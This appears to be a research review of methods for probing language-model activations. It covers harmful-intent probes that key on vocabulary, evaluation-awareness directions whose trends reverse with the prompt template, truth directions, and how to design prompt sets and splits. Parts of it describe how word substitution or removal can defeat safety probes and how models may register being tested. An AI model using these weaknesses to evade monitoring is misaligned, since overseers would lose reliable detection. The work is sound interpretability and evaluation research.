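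The paraphrasing experiment is convincing about false alarms, but it doesn't test harmful requests in a new sentence pattern. It covers only harmful and harmless requests in the original pattern and harmless requests in a new one. If the probes detect only the pattern, they should classify paraphrased harmful requests as benign, but if they also detect harm, they should still flag many of them. The failures on new datasets suggest that the probes detect only the pattern, but those datasets differ in more than sentence pattern.

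The word replacements could also have affected the scores. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for harmless words that resembled the harmful ones in sound or form, such as "book" for "bomb". This can produce strange sentences, and paraphrasing may have made them more natural as well as changing their pattern. Paraphrasing equally strange prompts that began as harmless requests would show how much of the improvement came from more natural wording.

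Probes on the hidden state after the first layer were 94% to 98% accurate on prompts from the training sources. After one layer, the last token has had little opportunity to combine information about what a request would lead to, so the probes probably separated the classes by vocabulary and layout.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were malicious, 96.5% to 100% of the answers were correct. The researchers infer that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to use this knowledge. However, the prompts came from Alpaca, Dolly (another benign dataset), AdvBench and HarmBench, which are also easy to sort by vocabulary. Asking the models about the altered prompts would be a fairer comparison.

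### When the ranking reverses

Removing words from prompts can produce an even larger change than replacing them. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that removing highly predictive words lowered the AUROC of probes for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10 in several language models.

An AUROC of 0.10 is far below the 0.5 expected by chance. It means that a malicious prompt scores higher than a benign one in only 10% of pairs, so reversing the sign of every score would raise the AUROC to 0.90. The probe's scores therefore still separate the two classes of altered prompts well, but in the wrong order.

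A probe that only counts suspicious words shows how this could happen. Suppose every malicious prompt contains three such words and every benign prompt contains one.

| Suspicious words removed from | Score of malicious prompts | Score of benign prompts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither class | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Both classes | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Malicious prompts only | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An AUROC near zero could result if the edits removed words mainly from the malicious prompts, exposed another feature that gives benign prompts higher scores, or shortened one class more than the other. The AUROC shows that the edits strongly affected the probes, but the abstract does not specify the removal procedure, so we can't distinguish between these explanations.

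A more basic problem with removing words is that it can also remove the intent. A request for instructions on making a bomb may no longer be harmful without the word "bomb", in which case a lower score would be correct and the original label would be wrong. *The Illusion of Intent* also includes a better test, in which benign and malicious prompts share vocabulary but differ in intent. Standard probes had weaknesses on this test too. Training on contrasting pairs improved the results substantially, but only in a pilot study.

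False alarms triggered by vocabulary are a practical problem because experts have legitimate reasons to use alarming terms. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes that monitor a text as it unfolds often misclassify harmless prompts containing sensitive biological terms. To reduce these errors, it requires evidence from several parts of the text before the probe raises an alarm.

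The same work provides some evidence that probes respond to more than particular tokens. Probes trained on base models reached an AUROC of up to 0.989 on models fine-tuned to use ciphers that replace individual characters. Enciphering changes the tokens, so the probes must use something the model recovers from the enciphered text. That could be the original words rather than the intent behind them.

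### Alarming words in both classes

Training data are more informative when both classes contain the same alarming words. XSTest includes harmful counterparts to its harmless prompts, such as a question about killing a person to match the one about killing a Python process. Tsatsos used all 450 prompts to study probes in four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and tested each probe on types of prompt that were absent from its training data, along with their harmful counterparts.

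The probes had average AUROCs between 0.878 and 0.931. The best text-only classifier, which used sequences of three to five characters, reached 0.728, so some textual cues remained. The probes outperformed it in all eight test groups for all four models. Their advantage cannot come just from detecting alarming words, because such words appear in both classes.

The advantage was smaller on prompts from OR-Bench, a separate collection of toxic requests and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Without further training, the probes had AUROCs of 0.669 to 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text classifier. For Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was 0.03, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

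| OR-Bench or Alpaca prompts | Share flagged by the probes |
|---|---|
| Toxic requests | 59–81% |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | 29–42% |
| Ordinary Alpaca instructions | 0–3% |

Ordinary instructions almost never caused a false alarm, so testing on those alone would have made the probes look much more reliable. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. Some of the apparent errors may be due to the labels, which come from OR-Bench's own moderation process instead of an independent judgment of harm.

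### Cues that point to the wrong answer

Shared vocabulary makes a surface cue uninformative. A stricter test makes the cue point to the wrong label, so that a probe relying on it should fail. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, did this with probes that predict what a model would need to answer a query. The probes make three yes–no judgments:

- Source: does the query need information from outside the prompt and the model's own knowledge?
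- Transformation: does it need calculation, comparison or other processing?
- World effect: does it ask for a change to something outside the model, such as booking a flight?

Together these judgments give eight classes. Half of the 1,600 training queries come largely from benchmarks, where some classes are still correlated with particular sources. The other half come from scenarios that each contain one query for every class. A scenario about travel, for example, would include both requests for information and requests to book something, so its subject can't predict the label.

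GPT-5 then wrote queries with cues that suggest a wrong answer to one of the judgments. One query mentions a report called "Current Stock", which seems to call for live inventory data, but the requested number is already in the query. As a check, Claude Sonnet 5 labeled the queries without seeing the proposed labels, and the researchers kept 220 queries. The table gives accuracy on the targeted judgment for probes on Llama 3.1 8B and for three classifiers that do not use its hidden states. One of these, E5, first turns each query into a vector with a separate language model trained to represent sentences.

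| Method | Source | Transformation | World effect | All 220 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word and word-pair counts | 61.04% | 44.29% | 79.45% | 61.82% |
| Word and character sequences | 64.94% | 44.29% | 76.71% | 62.27% |
| E5 sentence vectors | 55.84% | 55.71% | 75.34% | 62.27% |
| Hidden-state probes | 72.73% | 67.14% | 97.26% | 79.09% |

The probes got 174 of the 220 queries right, and the best other classifier got 137. The objection to the harmful-intent probes largely doesn't apply to this result. All the methods learned from the same labelled queries, so if the hidden states offered only the word patterns available to the text classifiers, misleading cues should have harmed the probes about as much. The comparison with E5 also makes it less likely that any good sentence embedding would have done equally well.

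The result is stronger for some judgments than for others. Choo and colleagues define world effect by the explicit verbs in the query, so "find a hotel" counts as a request for information even if the user wants to book one. A probe can therefore do well by detecting verbs, and the word-count classifier reached 79% on these queries. The source and transformation labels depend less on particular words, but the probes for those labels misclassified more than a quarter of the misleading queries.

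The probes also remained sensitive to the cues. They got all three judgments right on 94.02% of the 920 queries in the main test set, but on only 60.45% of the misleading queries. By the same measure, the text classifiers scored 83% to 86% on the main set and 36% to 39% on the misleading queries. Choo and colleagues found similar results in three other models with seven to nine billion parameters, where the probes scored 58% to 62% on the misleading queries.

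Language models wrote and checked the misleading queries, so these queries may share stylistic features that none of the text classifiers captures. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot rule out every stylistic shortcut. They also did not test whether the models use this information when choosing a tool, which would require changing the hidden states and observing what the models do.

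## How much does a concept direction depend on the prompts that defined it?

Researchers can place the same tasks in two templates, one that announces a test and one that describes ordinary use, instead of comparing benchmark questions with chatbot prompts. Subtracting the mean activation under one template from the mean under the other removes most of what is specific to the tasks. The difference still depends on the templates' wording, and the method includes no rule for choosing among the many ways to announce a test.

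Noël measured how much this choice matters, using six evaluation templates and six deployment templates. One evaluation template tells the model that human supervisors are watching the session. The deployment templates include a private chat and an agent partway through a job for a user. Noël put the same task text in all twelve and calculated the difference of means for each pair of evaluation and deployment templates, which gave 36 directions per model. A researcher might have reported any of these as the direction for evaluation awareness.

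### Agreement between the directions

Two directions from the same template pair, each calculated from a separate half of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. For directions from different template pairs, the average was 0.375, or an angle of about 68°. These figures come from activations averaged over the prompt, but final-token activations gave a similar contrast, with cosines of 0.984 and 0.352.

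Directions from the same template pair agree closely because both templates contain the same task text, which makes the difference between them nearly the same for every task. The direction from a single task had a cosine similarity of 0.9925 with the direction from the full set. Adding tasks therefore gives a more precise estimate of the difference between the two templates, but doesn't bring that difference any closer to the concept.

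Noël attributes 27.3% of the variance in the directions to a part common to all 36, 39.9% to the evaluation template and 31.5% to the deployment template. For directions of equal length, these shares translate into expected cosines:

| What two template pairs have in common | Expected cosine | Number of such partners for each direction |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluation template | 0.273 + 0.399 = 0.672 | 5 |
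| The deployment template | 0.273 + 0.315 = 0.588 | 5 |
| Neither template | 0.273 | 25 |

The average over all 35 partners is 0.375, which matches the measured figure. Two researchers who each write their own two templates should therefore expect a cosine of about 0.27.

Unrelated directions would have a cosine close to zero, so 0.27 still indicates a shared component. This component could represent evaluation or vocabulary. The three deployment templates that Noël prints all mention a user or another person to help, while the evaluation template printed with them mentions supervisors and scrutiny.

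A direction can be very consistent and still represent the wrong thing. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) calculates two directions for correct answers to multiple-choice science questions. The first is the average difference between the hidden state for a question with its correct answer and the state for the same question with no answer. The second replaces the no-answer state with the average state for the wrong answers. The table compares each direction's consistency (the length of the average difference divided by the spread of the differences across examples) with its accuracy at picking the right answer.

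| Model | Consistency, compared with no answer | Consistency, compared with wrong answers | Accuracy, compared with no answer | Accuracy, compared with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.4 | 8.1 | 26.1% | 44.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 49.4 | 9.0 | 35.1% | 61.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 27.2 | 10.1 | 27.6% | 66.5% |

In two of the three models, the more consistent direction had an accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing. It mostly represents the presence of an answer, which is the same for right and wrong answers.

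### Choosing the trend with model size

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, 2025) applied this kind of direction to evaluation awareness in one 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Later work used it to compare models. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, 2025) tested 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reported that scores rise with size. Manek (*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, 2026) tested 11 models and did not find this pattern. In the Gemma 2 family, the AUROC fell from 0.756 for the smallest model to 0.586 for the largest.

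Noël scored directions on the 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset that both of these studies had used. The score is the largest |AUROC − 0.5| at any layer, so 0 is chance and 0.5 is perfect separation. The table shows four Qwen2.5 models, with the evaluation template about supervisors paired with each of three deployment templates.

| Deployment template | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of model size |
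|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Service answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who tried only the first template would conclude that evaluation awareness grows with model size, but using only the third would lead to the opposite conclusion. Across all 36 template pairs, the correlations ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative.

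A correlation over four points can depend heavily on one of them. The −0.82, for example, comes almost entirely from the smallest model, since the other three have nearly identical scores. To check whether the slopes were noise, Noël split the test prompts in half at random 20 times and recalculated each template pair's slope on both halves. The two sets of slopes had a correlation of 0.776, or an estimated 0.874 for the full set of prompts. The slopes are therefore mostly reproducible for these four models. But the check didn't vary the models, so it doesn't show that a fifth model would continue either trend.

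Correlations of both signs also appeared in two other model families, Qwen3 (six models) and OLMo-2 (four models), with models of up to 32 billion parameters. Positive correlations were more common there, at 67% of template pairs in Qwen3 and 83% in OLMo-2. Even in OLMo-2, a single template pair chosen at random would have given a negative trend one time in six.

### Templates as a sample

In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark warned of the same mistake in experiments on language. Suppose a researcher times people as they read 20 nouns and 20 verbs. A statistical test that treats only the people as a random sample can show that these 20 nouns take longer to read than these 20 verbs. To conclude anything about nouns and verbs in general, the researcher also has to account for the chance that another 40 words would have given a different result. Clark called failing to do this the language-as-fixed-effect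 fallacy.

In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with more than one source of sampling and found that tests that allow for only one could, in extreme cases, produce false positives at more than ten times the intended rate. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) write in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* that Clark's critique had a profound effect on how researchers analysed studies of language and memory. A prompt template is a sampled stimulus in the same sense as Clark's words, so a study with one template pair has a sample size of one.

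Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues introduced in the 1960s, estimates how much such choices affect a measurement. It is usually applied to tests of people. An exam mark depends on the student, but also on the examiner and the questions, which are called facets. An examiner who gives everyone five extra points doesn't change the ranking of the students, but if examiners disagree about which students are better (an interaction between student and examiner), the ranking depends on who marked the exam.

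Noël treats the model as the student, the template as the examiner and blocks of test prompts as the questions. The reliability of a ranking of models that uses *k* templates and *n* blocks of items is

Eρ² = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘₜ/*k* + σ²ₘᵢ/*n* + σ²ᵣ/(*kn*))

σ²ₘ is the variance between models, σ²ₘₜ is the model-by-template interaction, σ²ₘᵢ is the model-by-item-block interaction, and σ²ᵣ is the remaining variance. A value of 1 means the ranking would be the same with any other templates and items, and 0 means the ranking contains no information about the models. A template that raises every model's score equally doesn't change the ranking, so the formula has no term for it.

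An invented example with variances of 1, 8, 0.5 and 2, in the order above, shows why the choice of what to average over matters:

| Templates | Item blocks | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 / (1 + 8 + 0.5 + 2) | 0.09 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 / (1 + 8 + 0.005 + 0.02) | 0.11 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.125) | 0.47 |
| 16 | 100 | 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.005 + 0.001) | 0.66 |

Using a hundred times as many items barely improves the ranking, because the interaction with the template still contributes 8. Using sixteen templates reduces that contribution to 0.5. Adding items helps only after that, when the two interactions are similar in size.

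*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) uses the same approach for surveys of what language models prefer. It divides the variance from the interaction between model and instrument by the sum of that variance and the model's own variance. A value near 1 means the result describes a particular pairing of model and instrument. In the invented example, the ratio is 8/(8 + 1), or 0.89.

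### How many templates a comparison needs

Differences between the four Qwen2.5 models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Reliability was 0.018 with one template pair and one sample of items. With unlimited items it would rise only to 0.021, which implies that the model-by-template interaction makes up about 98% of the combined variance from that interaction and from differences between models. With unlimited templates and the study's own number of item blocks, reliability would approach 0.541.

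The rankings show the same thing without variance estimates. The smallest model had the highest score under 11 template pairs, and the largest model did under 14. Kendall's *W*, which measures agreement between rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.066. In simulated designs of the same shape, where the models did differ, the median *W* was 0.740.

Noël estimates that a comparison would need about nine templates to reach a reliability of 0.80, a conventional standard, if models differ as much as the published scores suggest. That assumption is generous. The published scores for the four Qwen2.5 models span 0.102, but they come from one set of defining prompts, so the span includes the interaction between models and prompts that averaging is meant to remove. The averages over Noël's 36 template pairs span only 0.023. With the model variance that Noël measured in Qwen2.5, no number of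 templates would be enough without more items.

The variances measured in OLMo-2 give ten, so the figure of nine isn't purely hypothetical. But the calculation behind that figure also treats template pairs as interchangeable, although the study made them from only six evaluation templates and six deployment templates. Handling the two kinds of template separately gives a requirement of 56 evaluation templates and lowers the estimated reliability of the full design from 0.629 to 0.257.

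All these values are uncertain because so few models contribute to them. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a similar coefficient of 0.251 for safety scores from five models, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. Noël gives no interval for the 0.018. Across the three model families, refitted the same way, the coefficient ranged from 0.012 to 0.263. In every family, the interaction between model and template had a larger variance than the model did, so that finding is more reliable than any particular coefficient.

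The other main weakness is that Noël wrote the templates, and the size of the interaction increases with how varied they are. Noël argues that the templates are no more extreme than current practice because the correlations from the two earlier studies fall within the range this design produced. This is weak evidence, because a range from −0.99 to +0.94 includes almost every possible correlation.

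An anonymous blog post, *Hidden Evaluation Awareness*, provides better support because it varied a prompt that researchers had actually used. When building the direction, Nguyen and colleagues instructed the model to guess whether a text came from testing or deployment, but they left the instruction out when scoring the direction. Chaudhary and colleagues included it both times. The post tests all four combinations on Gemma 3 models. Adding the instruction while building the direction lowered the AUROC for the one-billion-parameter model but raised it substantially for the four-billion-parameter model, where the best layer also moved from the first to a late one. The instruction's effect therefore depended on the model, and this result doesn't rely on Noël's templates.

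*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compared three common prompting strategies and reported that the variance due to the prompt, including its interaction with the model, was small relative to other sources. The analysis covered only those three strategies and the model's output on individual items, so it doesn't contradict Noël. It suggests that researchers need to measure the effect of templates in each application.

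Details that papers rarely describe can matter even more than the template. Noël wrote 12 versions of the published procedure that all fit its description but differed in choices such as which layers to include and whether to shorten long prompts. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component. During the project, a change in the line-ending characters reversed the sign of a main result. Chaudhary and colleagues had already noticed a similar sensitivity in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model, whose default chat template gave much higher scores than two alternatives.

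### High scores without evaluation content

A direction's score also depends on the prompts used to test it. In the 400 test prompts, the evaluation examples are artificial multiple-choice questions and the deployment examples are real user requests. Devbunova had shown that a probe can succeed on such data by detecting format, and Noël found that word counts alone separate the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993.

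When two classes differ this much, even a random direction separates them to some extent. Let **δ** be the difference between the class means and **Σ** the covariance within the classes, in a space with *d* dimensions. Along a random direction, the expected squared distance between the means is |**δ**|²/*d*, and the expected variance within the classes is tr(**Σ**)/*d*, where tr(**Σ**) is the total variance over all dimensions. The number of dimensions cancels out of the ratio:

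squared separation ≈ |**δ**|² / tr(**Σ**)

If the classes differed by about one standard deviation along a single direction and not at all along the others, this ratio would be about 1/*d*. In the Qwen2.5 models, it was hundreds to thousands of times larger. At one layer, the formula predicts an average AUROC of 0.570 for a random direction, and the observed value was 0.599. Taking the best of 24 to 36 layers and counting a reversed ranking as a success raises the score further.

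Noël therefore compared published scores with those of control directions that should carry no information about evaluation. Manek had released about 200 questions, each with two answers. The original direction is the average difference between the activations for the two answers. For the control, Noël randomly flipped the sign of each question's difference before averaging, so that neither answer consistently stood for evaluation. Across four Qwen2.5 models and two prompt formats, the control directions' scores were 70% to 116% of the published scores and exceeded them in two of the eight cases.

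Random signs may not cancel the original direction completely. A small remnant could matter, because the AUROC doesn't depend on a direction's length and the score ignores its sign. The remnant could even dominate in a set like Noël's own, where every task gives nearly the same difference, but the released questions vary much more. Noël also tried random vectors that were unrelated to any prompt but changed gradually from layer to layer, as the real directions do. They scored about as well on the released set as the control with random signs, so a remnant probably does not explain the result.

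One published score exceeded the average control by at least two standard deviations with the first prompt format, and two others did with the second. No model passed with both formats. The results for refusal of harmful requests were also mixed. Across evaluation awareness and refusal, only three of 11 combinations of model and concept passed the same test.

Noël concludes only that these scores are poor evidence that the models represent being tested, not that they lack such a representation. For the smallest and largest of the four Qwen2.5 models, the average control direction had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.72. The newer *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports AUROCs above 0.7 at the best layer in six models with up to 49 billion parameters. Its probes used other prompts, so the control values don't apply to them, but an AUROC of 0.7 at the best layer is hard to interpret without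 a control on the same data.

### What the reanalysis upheld

The data that earlier researchers released allowed Noël to recheck four of their results.

| Published result | Reanalysis | Noël's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Scores rise with model size in 15 models (Chaudhary and colleagues) | Correlation falls from 0.600 to 0.561 after subtracting the gain expected from picking the best layer | Upheld |
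| The best layer shifts with model size in 11 models (Manek) | Resampling the test prompts moves the best layer across 26% of the layers in the median case, and up to 83% | Not established |
| Qwen2.5-7B has a score of 0.190 (Manek) | Control directions average 0.203 or 0.220, depending on the prompt format | Not established |
| Scores rise with size in one study and fall in the other | A single set of templates produces both trends | Effect of the template |

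The correlation in the first result holds after correcting for picking the best layer, which is the milder of the two tests. The other test, which uses the control directions, has not been run on this result. It would require the original prompts and new runs of all 15 models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters. Without it, the correlation could still reflect how well arbitrary directions separate the test prompts in larger models.

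Manek found that the best layer moved from near the end of the network in small Qwen 2.5 models (relative depth 0.96 to 0.97) to near the start in large ones (0.02 to 0.03), and suggested that larger models may represent evaluation more abstractly. Noël objects that the AUROC is nearly the same over many layers, so small changes in the test prompts can move the peak a long way. Chaudhary and colleagues also found the 32-billion-parameter model's peak at layer 2, which suggests the peak may be real, although they tested it on the same prompts. But a peak after only two layers could easily come from the multiple-choice format.

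The last verdict is too strong, because the data show that the template can reverse the trend but don't prove that it did so here. Both earlier studies appear to have built their directions from the same 203 questions by Nguyen and colleagues. Where they tested the same model families, they used different generations, as Noël acknowledges, and Chaudhary and colleagues left Qwen out of their main analysis. The instruction around the questions may also have differed, and the blog post's results suggest that this could matter. Noël also found that two of the released data files have their rows and columns swapped compared with the others, and that the sign of a published trend depends on which arrangement is correct.

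Chaudhary and colleagues excluded Qwen because its smaller models scored unexpectedly high, which they linked to reports that Qwen's training data contained benchmark questions. Contamination is a property of the model, so its effect should appear under any template. But in Noël's data, the small Qwen2.5 models outscored the large ones under 18 of the 36 template pairs. High scores for small models are therefore not enough to diagnose contamination.

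### Truth directions under different prompts

Truth directions also change with the prompt. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on true and false statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." They presented each statement either alone or between the question "Is the following correct?" and the word "Answer:". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two versions gave nearly perpendicular directions for simple facts. Replacing the question with other instructions to judge the statement, while keeping "Answer:", changed the directions very little.

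Poulis and colleagues then checked which part of the template caused the change. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference in the later layers. Leaving out "Answer:" produced a direction close to the one for the statement alone, so the question by itself was not enough to cause the change. They also replaced the question with text of the same token length, either "Read the following sentence." or the meaningless "Green table running bright." With "Answer:" still at the end, these prompts turned the direction away from the original in most layers, though by less than the instructions did.

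Much of the change in angle therefore seems to come from adding "Answer:" after the statement. The instruction had a more specific effect on how well probes transferred between tasks. At layer 25, a probe trained on single-operation equations, such as "37 + 15 = 52.", had an average AUROC of 0.96 on three kinds of factual statement without instructions and 1.0 with them. For equations with two operations, transfer was weak without instructions but reached 0.96 with them. The two control texts didn't produce this improvement. A change in wording can thus produce a low cosine between two directions but have little effect on what the probes can classify.

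The choice of layer matters too. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia." A probe that detects only whether the city and country belong together would show this reversal, because they match in true affirmative statements and in false negated ones. From the middle layers onwards, the probes transferred well to negated statements. A study of only one early layer could therefore wrongly conclude that the reversal is part of how the model represents truth at every layer.

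### Truth directions across tasks

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct. They used seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. In Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5 and transferred poorly. The exceptions were probes for similar tasks, such as two collections of general-knowledge questions, which had a cosine similarity above 0.7. In two small models, Armstrong and colleagues found even lower similarity between correctness directions for science questions, high-school biology and common misconceptions, with cosines between −0.15 and 0.15. In a third model, the directions were partially aligned.

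Azizian and colleagues describe cosines below 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, whereas Noël describes 0.375 as far from orthogonal. Two random directions in Qwen 2.5 7B typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. Many of the directions Azizian and colleagues compared could therefore share a component, even if it is too small for good transfer. The cosine between two probes explained only 35% of the variation in how well they transferred.

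Their more direct evidence comes from trying to build a probe for one task by combining the probes for the other six. Even the best weighted combination did worse than a probe trained on the task itself. Neither training on all six other datasets together nor using a more complex classifier solved the problem.

These experiments show that the probes depend on the task, but not which aspect of the task is responsible. The datasets differ in subject, length and layout as well as in the reasoning they require. When Azizian and colleagues plotted the hidden states, the points grouped mainly by task and secondarily by whether the answer was right.

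Poulis and colleagues kept the form more constant while making the task harder. They used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France", followed by a list of two or five cities. A two-city statement can be judged by checking whether both cities are in the country, but a five-city statement requires counting. On five-city lists, a probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of only 0.57, while one trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. The activations for five-city lists therefore contained information about truth, but the two-city probe's direction captured little of it. The five-city statements are also longer, and Poulis and colleagues say they cannot rule out an effect of length.

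## How can prompts be built and split so that wording cannot pass for content?

Researchers who write their own prompts can prevent many confounds before they record any activations. The confound between difficulty and length in Poulis and colleagues' statements is one example. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's hidden states represent the answer to a sum, and chooses 20 sums that pair each first number from 1 to 5 with each answer from 6 to 9.

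| First number | Answer 6 | Answer 7 | Answer 8 | Answer 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1+5 | 1+6 | 1+7 | 1+8 |
| 2 | 2+4 | 2+5 | 2+6 | 2+7 |
| 3 | 3+3 | 3+4 | 3+5 | 3+6 |
| 4 | 4+2 | 4+3 | 4+4 | 4+5 |
| 5 | 5+1 | 5+2 | 5+3 | 5+4 |

The researcher writes each sum in all 18 combinations of six openings ("What is", "Work out", "Tell me", "Now calculate", "Please solve" and "Quickly add") and three endings ("=", "?" and ":"), which makes 360 prompts. This is a crossed design, like Guda's set of questions, so neither the opening nor the ending carries any information about the answer. Some of the prompts are unnatural, such as "Tell me 3+4?", and the model may process them in an unusual way.

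The sums need the same care as the wording. Each first number appears once with every answer, so it can't predict the answer. The second number can't be balanced this way, because an 8 always goes with the answer 9 and a 1 with the answer 6. A rule based only on the second number could get 8 of the 20 sums right, or 40%, compared with 25% for guessing. A probe that scores 40% may therefore be using only the second number.

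### Matching what can be matched

If the tokeniser gives each word, digit and symbol its own token, all 360 prompts have six tokens and the sum is always in the same place, so length and position can't explain any difference between prompts. But a result from six-token prompts may not hold for longer ones. This study matches prompts on length, which removes length from the experiment, and crosses wording and ending, which lets the researcher measure their effects.

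The final token varies between prompts, but those with the same ending share it. Comparing sums only among prompts with the same ending therefore removes differences due to that token's own embedding, as Sun and colleagues' single template did, but it does not remove the effect of the opening.

The text of the task should be identical in every condition. Noël used a program to check this byte by byte before scoring any prompts. For the sums, the researcher should also compare the tokens, since a tokeniser may merge a digit with a neighbouring space in one prompt but not in another. Software can also add tokens without anyone noticing. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes how tokenising the output of a chat template a second time duplicated the start-of-text token for a Mistral model. With the duplicate, a probe was at chance (AUC 0.534). Removing the duplicate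 changed both the AUC and the choice of layer.

Contrast pairs are the strictest form of matching. "What is 3+4?" and "What is 3+5?" differ in one token, so their layout, length and ending can't explain a difference between their hidden states. But changing that token changes both the second number and the answer. A third prompt, "What is 2+5?", has the same answer as the first but different numbers. If the answer dominates the hidden states, the first prompt's hidden state should be closer to the third's than to the second's, even though the first and third prompts differ in two tokens.

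Researchers who use existing texts have to match them by choosing which ones to include. Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 ranges of length and drew as many chatbot prompts as benchmark questions from each range, which left 1,076 prompts per group. This matched the number of characters, but not necessarily the number of tokens. Brain-imaging researchers do something similar with trials they can't rerun. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions and sensory modalities* repeated its analysis on 100 random subsets of the trials, each balanced for the direction of the participant's response and the task rule.

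Length, vocabulary and tokenisation can't always all be matched at once. "Three plus four" may have as many tokens as "3+4", but "thirteen plus twenty-four" will usually be longer than "13+24" in a tokeniser that keeps two-digit numbers whole. Padding the shorter prompt would change its wording, and using only numbers with short names would restrict the sums. It is usually better to let the unmatched feature vary equally within every answer group and measure its effect.

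### What each split tests

A random split makes poor use of this design. If the researcher sets aside 72 of the 360 prompts for testing, the training set will contain, on average, about 14 of the 17 other versions of each test prompt's sum. About 96% of test prompts will have a training prompt that differs only in the last character. A probe can therefore do well by memorising the label for each sum, such as "3+4".

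Such overlap can greatly inflate a probe's score. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) compares two ways of splitting ScientistQA, a dataset with several questions about each person. A small neural-network probe on a Llama model had an AUROC of 0.904 with a random split, but 0.765 when all questions about a person were on the same side of the split. The drops for Mistral and Qwen were 0.186 and 0.150. Another detection method lost at most 0.026 on the same questions, so the size of the drop depends on the method as well as the data.

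Overlap can also push a score below chance. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* uses pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. When a random split put one member of a pair in training and the other in testing, a probe tended to give the test example its partner's label, and accuracy at one layer was 0.244, compared with 0.56 when pairs stayed together. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports both inflated and below-chance scores in an earlier version of the same work. One probe scored 84.5% because its test set contained exact negatives of its training examples. Another scored 21.75% because 74% of its test replies had a partner with the opposite label in training. The remedy is to split by the unit that generates the examples and to check that no unit appears in both sets.

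For the arithmetic study, that unit is the sum. "2+5" and "5+2" should also stay together, since they contain the same tokens and have the same answer. The set has six mirrored pairs, so it contains 14 independent groups. A convenient test set is 3+3, 1+6, 4+4 and 3+6, which has one sum for each answer and no mirrored partners in training.

| Held out for testing | Test prompts | Training prompts | What a high score supports |
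|---|---|---|---|
| A random 20% | 72 | 288 | The probe works on new versions of familiar sums |
| Four sums | 72 | 288 | It works on new sums in familiar wordings and endings |
| One wording | 60 | 300 | It works on familiar sums in a new wording |
| One ending | 120 | 240 | It works on familiar sums after a new final token |
| Four sums and one wording | 12 | 240 | It works on new sums in a new wording |

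Holding out only a wording leaves every sum in the training set, so the probe may succeed because the model represents the pair of numbers in the same way after every opening, regardless of how it represents the answer. When only sums are held out, the direction for the answer may fail outside the six wordings used in training. The split in the last row holds out both, which leaves 108 prompts unused because each shares either its sum or its wording with the test set.

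Some researchers choose their splits by the claim they want to make. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) specifies separate splits for new prompts, new identifiers and new blocks of vocabulary. Under a rule set in advance, it would report no result for new identifiers if one group of linked records made up more than 20% of the data or if there were fewer than 25 groups. Choo and colleagues kept all eight queries from a scenario in the same split and reserved five subject areas for testing.

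Held-out tests don't always lower the score. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) studies probes that detect errors inserted into reasoning. Keeping all variants of a problem on the same side of the train-test split changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 in each of five models, and the AUROC stayed above 0.91 on error types missing from the training data. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), probes for grammaticality also worked on new grammatical phenomena. Their accuracy was still higher within a phenomenon than across phenomena, by 14.0% at one position in the sentence and 6.64% at the end.

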